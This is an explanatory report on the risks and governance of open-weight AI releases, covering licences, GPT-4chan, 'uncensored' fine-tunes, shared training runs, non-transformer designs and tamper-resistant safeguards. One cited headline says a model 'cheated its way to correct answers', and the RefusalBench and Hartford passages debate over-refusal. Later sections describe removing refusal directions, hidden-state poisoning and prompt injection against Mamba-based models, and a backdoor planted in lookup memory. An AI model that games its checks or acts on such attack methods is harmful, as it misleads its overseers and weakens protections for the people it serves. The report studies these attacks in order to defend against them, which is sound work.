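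BigScience had much more formal governance than EleutherAI. Participants agreed on an ethical charter and divided into working groups on matters such as data, evaluation and law. They planned from the start to publish their model, BLOOM, so they mainly had to decide the conditions. EleutherAI had chosen a permissive licence for GPT-NeoX-20B, but BigScience wrote a new one, the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone download, change and sell the model but forbids 13 uses. Among other things, people may not use BLOOM to harm minors, spread falsehoods to hurt someone, give medical advice, or publish generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on recipients.

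A licence that forbids certain uses can restrict careful users more than harmful ones, because it mainly restrains those with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A hospital will not build even a safe symptom checker on BLOOM if the licence forbids medical advice, but a spammer can ignore the terms as easily as LLaMA's anonymous users could.

The licence's restrictions have some force against a known offender. The licensor can write to a company that breaks them, and a website that hosts a derivative can cite the breach as grounds for removing it. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce them. Copyright protects what people create, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights, which a training program computes. If it doesn't, the licence is at most a contract with those who accepted it, and someone who got a copy from a stranger may never have agreed to it. A temporary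 workshop is also poorly placed to sue. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody has the technical means to do it.

### GPT-4chan

A month before BLOOM came out, Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He then used bots to post the model's output on the board thousands of times without telling its users. Afterwards he put the weights on Hugging Face.

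EleutherAI had argued that dangerous groups could train their own models, but it did not have people like Kilcher in mind. He was one person with a modest budget, and he could make GPT-4chan only because GPT-J was free to download.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers signed it. Liang had proposed a review board for access to models weeks earlier. The signatories accepted that there can be good reasons to train a toxic model, such as building a filter for hate speech, but they objected to releasing the bots on people. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown any actual harm. He may have been right, since the board was already full of toxic posts. But its users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and a university ethics committee would have asked about their consent beforehand.

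Hugging Face first disabled the model's browser demo but left the weights up with a warning. It then blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere. Hugging Face, which had not made the model, reviewed it only after its release and under public pressure. A fine-tuner who attracts less attention than Kilcher may not face any review.

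### "Uncensored" models

Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" derivatives, whose makers have removed the original model's refusals, and few cause controversy. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of these versions followed OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The makers are often individuals working under pseudonyms, and they need only an account to publish.

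Eric Hartford, who made several of the best-known early uncensored models, set out the case for them in a 2023 blog post. He complained that popular models shared the political leanings of the American company whose chatbot had generated much of their training data, and argued that people of other countries, religions and opinions deserved models of their own. He also argued that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. He believed that a program on someone's own computer should do what its owner asks, and that people who want to add their own values to a model need to start with one that doesn't have somebody else's. In his model cards, he compares an uncensored model to a knife or a car and tells users that they are responsible for what they do with it.

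His strongest argument is his objection to a few companies setting the limits of acceptable conversation for everyone. His comparison with cars is weaker, because carmakers have to crash-test their products and drivers need a licence. His position is also more convincing when the consequences of a request fall on the person who made it than when they fall on someone who didn't choose the model's alignment, such as a person harassed with the help of an uncensored model.

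Nous Research, an American company, has turned the same idea into a product line. Its late-2025 model card, *Hermes 4.3 36B*, describes the model as "aligned to **you**". Nous started from a base model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so it did not have to remove ByteDance's refusals. It created its own instruction training and aimed for few refusals from the start.

The card's only safety-related figure comes from RefusalBench, a test Nous wrote to measure how often a model answers requests that other models commonly refuse. Hermes 4.3 answered 74.6% of them, GPT-5 11.3% and the smaller gpt-oss 4.8%. Nous presents a high score as good, though the technical report on Hermes 4 counts refusals as correct on three subjects, including harm to children and suicide. The score combines requests that models refuse out of excessive caution with ones they have good reason to refuse, so it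 can't show how much of the difference between models is useful. It also doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone do harm. Nous did publish all the responses and scores, so outsiders can examine them.

### Training without one data centre

Hermes 4.3 is also part of a different effort, to train models on computers that belong to many owners. This is difficult because the machines have to exchange so much data. In ordinary training, each machine uses its own share of the text to compute how every parameter should change, and all the machines average their results before the next step. For a model of 72 billion parameters, at four bytes each, that means exchanging 288 gigabytes per step. This is manageable inside a data centre, but sending that much data once over a 1 Gbit/s connection would take 38 minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

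Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how a company called Covenant AI got round this. Each participant starts a round with the same parameters, θ, takes 30 training steps alone, and computes the difference Δ between its old and new parameters. It divides these differences into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each. Every number it sends takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The whole update is then about 2 gigabytes and takes 16 seconds to upload at the same speed. The participant keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's update. With R participants, the new parameters are

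θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

where α sets the size of the step. Everyone applies the same formula to the same updates, so everyone finishes the round with an identical model.

Strangers who join could send useless updates or copy each other's work to collect the cryptocurrency that the project pays. A program called the validator tests a sample of the updates by checking whether each one improves the model's predictions. It also assigns each participant a portion of the data. If an update helps more with other text than with the assigned portion, the participant probably didn't do the work, and the participant's score drops.

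Two better-known efforts are Prime Intellect's INTELLECT series and Psyche, Nous Research's training network. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. Untrusted machines generated the answers, while machines the company trusted computed the changes to the model. Psyche divides the training itself among machines. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that 24 machines in different data centres together processed 144,000 word fragments a second, about as fast as conventional training.

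| Model | Date | Parameters | Starting point | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | From scratch | Up to 14 approved machines |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Trusted machines for updates, open network for answers |
| Consilience (Psyche) | 2025 | 40 billion | From scratch | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-3 | November 2025 | 106 billion | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base model | One cluster of 512 processors |
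| Hermes 4.3 (Psyche) | Late 2025 | 36 billion | ByteDance's Seed-OSS base model | 24 machines |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | From scratch | Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 processors |

Prime Intellect carried out both stages of training for the most recent INTELLECT model on a single cluster over two months, according to *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), so it is not a many-owner model. Half of the models in the table began as the work of a Chinese company, which had already paid for the most expensive part of the training. In the last row, "anyone" means anyone with a machine that costs several hundred thousand dollars. Covenant-72B had 70 contributors, according to a press release from its rival 0G Labs (2026), which disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest model of its kind. 0G Labs says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, and has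 promised to publish the weights of a retrained version.

### Who could refuse a release?

For each model in the table, a company organised the run and published the result, so it could have postponed or cancelled the official release. But it could not have been sure of keeping the weights private, because other participants needed copies. Each Covenant participant needs the complete current model to compute its next update, and the machines that generated answers for INTELLECT-2 needed a copy too. Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week, even though Meta had shared it only with approved researchers. When a run admits strangers, the weights could leak from the first day, so to reliably prevent publication the organiser would have to decide against it before training starts.

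This applies less to the instruct version. Covenant AI did the chat training separately after the shared run, so it could have tested or withheld that version without anyone else's agreement.

Individual participants have little say. A participant who thought the model was becoming dangerous could disconnect, but Covenant's system always keeps a few more participants than it needs, so someone else would soon replace them. Only a large walkout would slow training. When participation fell during the run, the organisers extended the training schedule to compensate. The validator has more power because it selects which updates count, but it scores them by whether they improve the model's predictions, so an update that teaches the model something dangerous passes as easily as any other.

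Nous would like to reduce the organiser's role as well. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* gives "censorship-resistant" training as an aim and says the company will screen participants at first and open the network later. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, also from Nous, says that programs on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, coordinate the runs without a human intermediary. For now, this applies more to the mechanics of a run than to who controls it. Nous still chose the data and base model for Hermes 4.3, and it trained a second version conventionally for comparison, so it did not need the network to make the model. If outsiders could one day start and pay for runs themselves, there might be no organiser to raise objections with.

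The models are not yet good enough for this to matter much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Lidin and colleagues measured 24.2% for a Consilience checkpoint, about what guessing would give. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. This is a large improvement for shared training, but Covenant-72B is still years behind the best open-weight models, which come from companies with their own clusters.

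### Where responsibility can attach

Four or five parties may handle one of these models before anyone uses it. For example, the model card for Hermes 4.3 lists most of the parties involved.

| Role | For Hermes 4.3 | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | ByteDance | Filter the training data, test the base model, withhold it | Control what others make from it |
| Fine-tuner | Nous Research | Choose what the model refuses, test it again, describe the changes | Recall copies |
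| File host | Hugging Face | Add a warning, restrict downloads, remove the page | See what people do with their copies |
| Model host | Nous Portal, Chutes | Filter requests, close accounts | Affect copies on private machines |
| User | Anyone | Decide what to ask and how to use the answer | Check what went into the training |

The group that trains a model has the most options, because it acts before any copies exist and can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Its excuse is that it can't foresee every derivative. That was reasonable for EleutherAI in the case of GPT-4chan in 2022. It is weaker now, because someone will almost certainly make an uncensored version of any popular model, and the developer can test such a version before publishing.

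A fine-tuner knows best what it has changed. Kilcher could have published GPT-4chan for research without running the bots, and Nous could report what Hermes 4.3 can do where it no longer refuses. The host acts fastest after a complaint, but only on its own site. Hartford would place nearly all the responsibility on users. They are to blame for deliberate misuse, but holding them responsible does little to prevent it when they are anonymous, and it is unfair to those who can't know how a model was altered.

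Trainers and fine-tuners differ widely in what they publish about safety. Senghaas and colleagues report INTELLECT-3's scores in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, but their report has no section on safety. Much of the model's conversational training data came from a DeepSeek model's answers, so it has probably picked up some of that model's refusals, but the report gives no measurements of them. Lack of money is unlikely to explain the omission. Prime Intellect raised $130 million in July 2026 and claims annualised revenue of over $100 million from renting computers and selling training tools, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Nous Research also sells access to its models, through Nous Portal. Although both companies use the language of community development, they are businesses that have the means to pay for safety tests.

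EleutherAI still publishes its models openly, but it no longer competes to release the largest model. It became a non-profit institute in 2023 and has 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Safety is one of its three areas of work, and includes research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

Petropoulos and colleagues want more capable models to meet stricter conditions before release, instead of each developer deciding for itself. In the most dangerous fields, they would perhaps limit access to verified users. A company with its own data centre could follow such a rule. A collective could too, if it agreed on the rule before the training run and kept the weights among people it trusts, but it would have to give up open participation.

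## Do non-transformer models change the release question?

GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral 7B are all transformers, which process text using a mechanism called attention. RWKV, a model from another community project, works without attention, and several companies have since released models that use little or none of it. These designs need less memory for long texts, so more people might be able to run them. Researchers developed most of their tools for studying and controlling refusals on transformers, so those tools may not work as well on other designs. So far the evidence suggests that a model's design matters more for how a developer should test and protect a release than for whether to publish it.

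### Attention and fixed-size memory

In each layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token (a word or word fragment). To process a new token, attention compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values. The program has to keep these keys and values in a cache, which grows with the text. The attention work per token grows too, so doubling the length of a text makes the total about four times as large.

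A recurrent model has a state instead, a block of numbers of fixed size that it updates after each token. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent models with roots in control theory. In simplified form, Mamba's update is

hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ × xₜ

where x is the input and h is the state. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. When it is close to 1 the model keeps what it has stored, and when it is close to 0 it erases it.

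Suppose a model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers. A plain transformer caches 2 × 32 × 4,096 numbers per token, or 0.5 MiB. An RWKV-style model of the same width has 64 heads per layer, each with a state of 64 by 64 numbers. That makes 32 × 64 × 64 × 64 numbers, or 16 MiB, however long the text is. The transformer's cache reaches that size after 32 tokens.

Many newer transformers save memory by sharing keys and values across several attention heads, and hybrid models use attention in only some of their layers. The table compares all four designs at the same dimensions.

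| Length of text | Plain transformer | Transformer, four heads sharing | Hybrid, attention in one layer of eight | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 512 MiB | 128 MiB | 78 MiB | 16 MiB |
| 32,768 tokens | 16 GiB | 4 GiB | 2 GiB | 16 MiB |
| 131,072 tokens | 64 GiB | 16 GiB | 8 GiB | 16 MiB |

A fixed-size state can hold only so much information. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that early models with such a state only added to it, so old and new information eventually blurred together. RWKV-7 removes part of what it has stored under a key before writing the new value. Hybrid models keep some attention layers so that they can still look up earlier text exactly.

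### Who released these models, and how

None of the main releases needed a new route. Their makers put the weights on Hugging Face, mostly under permissive licences.

| Model | Maker and date | Design | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Albert Gu and Tri Dao, December 2023 | State-space | Apache 2.0 |
| StripedHyena | Together AI, December 2023 | Hybrid | Apache 2.0 |
| Jamba | AI21 Labs, March 2024 | Hybrid, seven-eighths Mamba | Apache 2.0, later AI21's own |
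| Falcon Mamba | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi, August 2024 | State-space | The institute's own |
| RWKV-7 | RWKV Project, March 2025 | Recurrent | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA, December 2025 | Hybrid with Mamba-2 | NVIDIA's own |

In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the design it intends for its next generation of models. The model has 176 billion parameters and uses Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent layer.

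RWKV belongs to the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch, and several people behind RWKV-7 are also at EleutherAI, so it raises the same questions about who is responsible for a community release. The project published four RWKV-7 models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, with the training code and a list of the data. The paper's table of contents lists experiments on language, recall, long texts, speed and board games, but no safety evaluation. The original Mamba models were base models, so they had no refusals to test.

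Outside researchers later measured how often some of these models comply with harmful requests made without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), Falcon Mamba complied with 10.5% of the requests and its successor, Falcon3-Mamba, with none. The two transformers tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, complied with 2.5% and 26.5%. A model's refusal training therefore seems to matter more than whether it has attention. We cannot tell from these figures what the makers tested before release, and the study did not cover StripedHyena or Jamba.

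### Does cheaper memory let more people run a capable model?

A recurrent design saves memory on long texts, but it doesn't shrink the weights. In a model with 7 billion parameters and roughly the dimensions in the memory example, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes then has room for about 19,000 tokens with a plain transformer, or about 76,000 if each group of four heads shares its keys and values. A recurrent model would have no such limit. Someone running a model at home could notice the difference when it reads a large software project, but not when it answers short questions.

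Jamba 1.7 Mini's 52 billion parameters take up 104 gigabytes at two bytes each, regardless of the text's length, which is more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. A smaller cache matters more to a company that hosts a model for thousands of people, because every conversation needs its own cache.

Recurrent designs may also make fine-tuning cheaper. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024), a study of how Mamba responds to small numerical errors, found that Mamba tolerated low-precision fine-tuning better than transformers did. Combining low precision with a method that trains only a few parameters more than halved training time and nearly tripled memory efficiency. Cheaper fine-tuning helps people who want to adapt a model to their own language or trade, as well as people who want to remove its refusals. But fine-tuning a small transformer is already cheap,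 so these savings probably won't make it affordable for many more people.

This argument is based on arithmetic rather than a count of users. It suggests that recurrent designs let more people do long-context work with small and medium models, but they don't make it possible to run a near-frontier model on a laptop.

### Do safety tools built for transformers still work?

Researchers can test a model of any design by sending it prompts and reading its answers. Methods for examining a model's internals are less certain to transfer to non-transformer models, since researchers would expect those methods to depend partly on attention.

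Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such methods on Mamba and RWKV. One reads off a model's tentative next-word prediction at each layer, and it worked about as well as on transformers. Another tests whether a model's internal activity (the numbers passing between its layers) reveals the right answer even when its output is wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a simple classifier on the internal activity from prompts that mentioned "Alice" instead, where the model answered truthfully. The classifier could still pick out correct answers in the "Bob" prompts, including on harder questions.

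The third method, steering, gave weaker results. The researchers averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between examples with and without some behaviour, then added that average to the model's activity as it ran. This shifted the probability of some behaviours by up to 0.15 in Mamba, compared with up to 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same text. It had little or no effect on refusal in either model. At 7 billion parameters, steering refusal had a smaller effect on RWKV than on Llama 2.

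Bosco and Srinivasan got stronger results two years later. They also calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it makes the model comply more often. To test whether different designs share this direction, they gave two models the same prompts and fitted a rotation that aligned their internal activity. A rotation preserves a pattern's shape, so it can't simply create a refusal direction in the second model. They then rotated Llama's direction into another model and removed it there.

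| Model | Complies before | After removing Llama's direction | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon Mamba result is convincing because removing the model's own direction had nearly the same effect (41.5%). The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker, since even a random direction made the model comply with a third of the requests. There was only one suitable version each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2, a hybrid, so nobody yet knows whether other versions would behave the same way.

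The place to measure did not transfer. Bosco and Srinivasan got a usable direction from each layer's output before the model adds it to the running total that passes from layer to layer. A direction measured in the running total tended to produce broken text. That may partly explain the weak steering results of 2024, which came from the running total. Someone who moves a monitoring tool to a new design therefore has to find the right place to measure and refit the tool, but does not need a new method.

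They also built a safeguard that checks each prompt with a detector and strengthens the refusal direction if the prompt looks harmful. Against an attack that pushes a model to begin its answer by agreeing, the safeguard cut compliance from 98% to 5% in Falcon Mamba and from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6. It did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector flagged a prompt, and a well-known role-play prompt got past RWKV-6's detector every time. It works only if the attacker can't change the weights or switch off the detector, so it protects only hosted models.

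The same recipe helps people who remove refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge this and expect it to matter most for state-space and hybrid models, because good tools for "uncensoring" transformers already existed. An unusual design may have somewhat protected a model's refusals while few people knew how to find them, but developers shouldn't count on that protection lasting.

### A weakness that transformer tests can miss

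A model that can't look back at earlier text depends entirely on its state, which an attacker can try to overwrite. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) gave models a scientific abstract, a short disruptive phrase, six unrelated abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's average score fell from 0.24 without the phrase to 0.09 with it. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, never dropped below 0.98.

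Mamba scored poorly even without an attack, and it was a base model, while SmolLM3 had instruction training. Pythia, a transformer base model trained on the same data as Mamba, was a closer match, but it scored only 0.03 before the attack, so its score could hardly fall. The case for a weakness specific to the design therefore rests largely on the mathematics of the state, which shows how a few chosen tokens can shrink what the state retains from earlier tokens. This doesn't conflict with the finding that Mamba is stable under small numerical errors, since the attacker picks tokens that cause a large change.

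Jamba's attention layers protected it from the same phrases. The researchers then tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is reading. Adding several disruptive phrases to the hidden instructions raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. One of those phrases on its own, a false claim that the task was already finished, raised the score by about 46% on both Jamba and the larger Llama. The test therefore doesn't clearly show how much of Jamba's weakness comes from its recurrent layers.

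Developers have reason to add a test of this kind before releasing a recurrent or hybrid model, particularly one that will read documents from strangers. Such a test has little bearing on whether a malicious user could do more harm with the weights, because the victim here is the person running the model.

### Does a converted model keep its refusals?

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers also convert existing transformers. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a two-stage conversion. The first stage trains a simpler form of attention to imitate the original attention. The second starts Mamba-style layers from the result and trains the whole model further. The other parts of each layer begin as copies of the transformer's. Earlier attempts to convert in one step often lost much of the original model's performance.

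No published experiment seems to measure refusals before and after such a conversion. Studies of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, give indirect and mixed evidence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to improve their reasoning became systematically less safe. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model learned from a safer one of the same size. Early in training, when asked for tools to collect email addresses, it apologised but named some anyway. Later in training, it refused. This is only one example, but it suggests that refusals can pass from teacher to student when the training covers them.

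A conversion trained mostly on ordinary text might well lose some refusals without anyone noticing. Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance, as Help Net Security reports, warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while its performance stays intact, and the usual benchmarks would not reveal this. Whoever converts a model can check by sending the same harmful requests to both versions, which costs very little compared with the conversion. Until someone does, the original developer's safety results shouldn't be assumed to hold for the converted model. (How long refusal training lasts under deliberate attack is a separate problem, and one that transformers share.)

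### A backdoor in lookup memory

Some newer models have another kind of memory, a lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a design called Engram, in which the last few tokens determine which rows to fetch. A gate then controls how much of the fetched information is added to the model's computation. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such memory in two of its layers and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a related form in one. Qwen's table has about 51 billion parameters, or roughly 100 gigabytes at two bytes each. It can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a graphics processor's, so this feature also makes a large model somewhat easier to run.

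Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted their backdoor, mentioned earlier, in this kind of memory. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first built a very small model with Engram memory and trained the backdoor into the memory alone. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time. It almost never worked when they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, which confirmed that the backdoor acted through the memory.

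They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, leaving the table untouched and changing only the parameters that process what the model fetches from it. With the trigger present, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one test set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0% without it. The altered model answered 84% of a set of ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87% for the original, so a user would be unlikely to notice the change.

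The attacker has to alter the model and persuade others to download that copy. Anyone can do this with an ordinary transformer too, as ProjectDiscovery showed with its backdoored Qwen2.5 model. Only the place to look for the change is new. A company that checks only the main network, or only the memory table, would miss the change to Qwen. Fogel and colleagues recommend a signed list covering every part of the model, and their checking program rejected the altered version.

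### Which release arguments depend on the design?

The main argument against releasing a dangerous model applies equally to all these designs. Once someone has downloaded Falcon Mamba, its developer can't recall that copy or see how it is used, and the same is true of LLaMA. The harm a model could help with depends on what it knows and can do. RWKV-7 is a low-risk release because its largest version is small, not because it is recurrent, and a hybrid as capable as the best transformers would need the same scrutiny. The main arguments for release don't depend on attention either. Outside researchers do have an extra reason to want the weights of an unfamiliar design, because they need them to find out where their tools work.

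The design matters more once a developer has decided to publish. A recurrent model needs tests for attacks on its state, a converted model needs its refusals measured again, and a model with lookup memory needs a signature that covers the memory too. The design affects the decision itself only for long-context use. If a dangerous task requires a model to work through very long texts, a recurrent or hybrid version could let people with cheaper hardware do it, so the developer should test that version at the lengths those people could afford.

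## Can an open-weight model's safeguards be made to last?

To guard against misuse, developers can put filters and monitoring around a model, train it to refuse harmful requests, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Filters and monitoring do nothing once someone runs the weights without them, and people can remove refusals cheaply. Keeping knowledge out has been much more durable in tests, though mostly in small models and in biology. It looks least promising for hacking, because hacking knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

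### What survives the download

A hosted chatbot usually has separate programs that check requests and answers. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, but users can trivially disable them, as *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out. Filters still help people who want them, such as a school that runs its own tutoring model, but someone planning a crime would leave them off. Mistral offers one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

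Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download and works for anyone who doesn't modify the model. But people can remove refusals at little cost and with little loss of ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, which would explain why the model loses so little ability when refusals are removed.

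If the knowledge was never in the model, removing the safeguards cannot recover it. An attacker has to train the model on the subject, which takes suitable documents as well as computing time.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | The developer runs and updates them | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Refusal training | Works alongside the filters | Present at first, cheap to remove |
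| Absence of knowledge | Limits what any user can get | Stays until someone teaches the model or supplies the text |

### Refusals that were never there

An open-weight model may comply with harmful requests even before anyone tampers with its safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

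The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result when it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks had little effect on the refusals and often made the answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, the model complied less than the other Chinese models tested but much more than the American ones.

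CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Such a task contains no evidence that the user is a criminal, and a security team might write the same request.

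GLM-5.2 therefore had some refusal training, but its refusals seem to have depended on how a request was worded. SaferAI tested only a selection of tasks, and the model might refuse others, but a user who avoids stating a bad purpose may meet no resistance. Similarly, the security company Irregular ran the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks and met no refusals, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

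A developer might accept this to help defenders, as Mistral argued for Large 4, but then it can't also count refusals as a reason the release is safe.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford asked whether a model never trained on text about biological threats would be harder to misuse than one trained not to discuss them.

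The screening process had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched all the training text for key terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology with possible uses in weapons. This search passed about 92% of the training documents without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain threat-related material. Documents above a threshold were left out. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

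For most of the text, though, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, which was over 8% of the total and included many harmless ones. They used the classifier for one of their filtered models, and only in the last phase of training, which covered 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. The main results therefore come from a crude filter that tended to remove too much.

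The researchers trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model evaluated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

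Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the documents they had drawn the key terms from. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than the alternatives for up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once) and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which stands in for a company adapting a model to its own work, didn't restore the knowledge.

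The team saw no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. That is encouraging, but the models were weak for their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. Standard tests could also miss subtler damage from removing so much text.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble because few people have the expertise. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

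### When the text is supplied

A filtered model can still use information missing from its training data if that information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the summary was included. Many models now work as agents that can search the web, so a filtered model may look up the facts it lacks.

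O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is good when the document gives a complete answer in plain language, but weaker when the user needs help understanding a technical paper or combining several. Experts also search better than laymen because they know what to look for. The same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still hinder an agent with web access. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

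The same weakness could be an advantage in a hosted model, because a company could run a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for researchers it has vetted. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to whatever database they like.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive. Many researchers have therefore tried to add safeguards to finished models, using methods that go further than refusal training.

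Circuit breaking aims to scramble the model's handling of harmful subjects. It trains the model so that harmful text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before the training, while the model processes harmless text as usual. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in ways chosen to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. TAR simulates attempts to tamper with the model during training, so that real attempts will make less progress.

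| Method | Under further training | When the prompt contains dangerous text |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Struggled in outside tests, and damaged fluency and other abilities | Not tested in *Deep Ignorance* |
| Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training | Failed quickly, even after harmless fine-tuning | Resisted, until attackers also fine-tuned the model |
| Data filtering | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Did not resist |
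| Filtering and circuit breaking together | About as good as filtering alone, or slightly better | Resisted, until attackers also fine-tuned the model |

Combining data filtering with circuit breaking is the best of these defences, since filtering protects against fine-tuning and circuit breaking protects against relevant text supplied in the prompt. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied that text.

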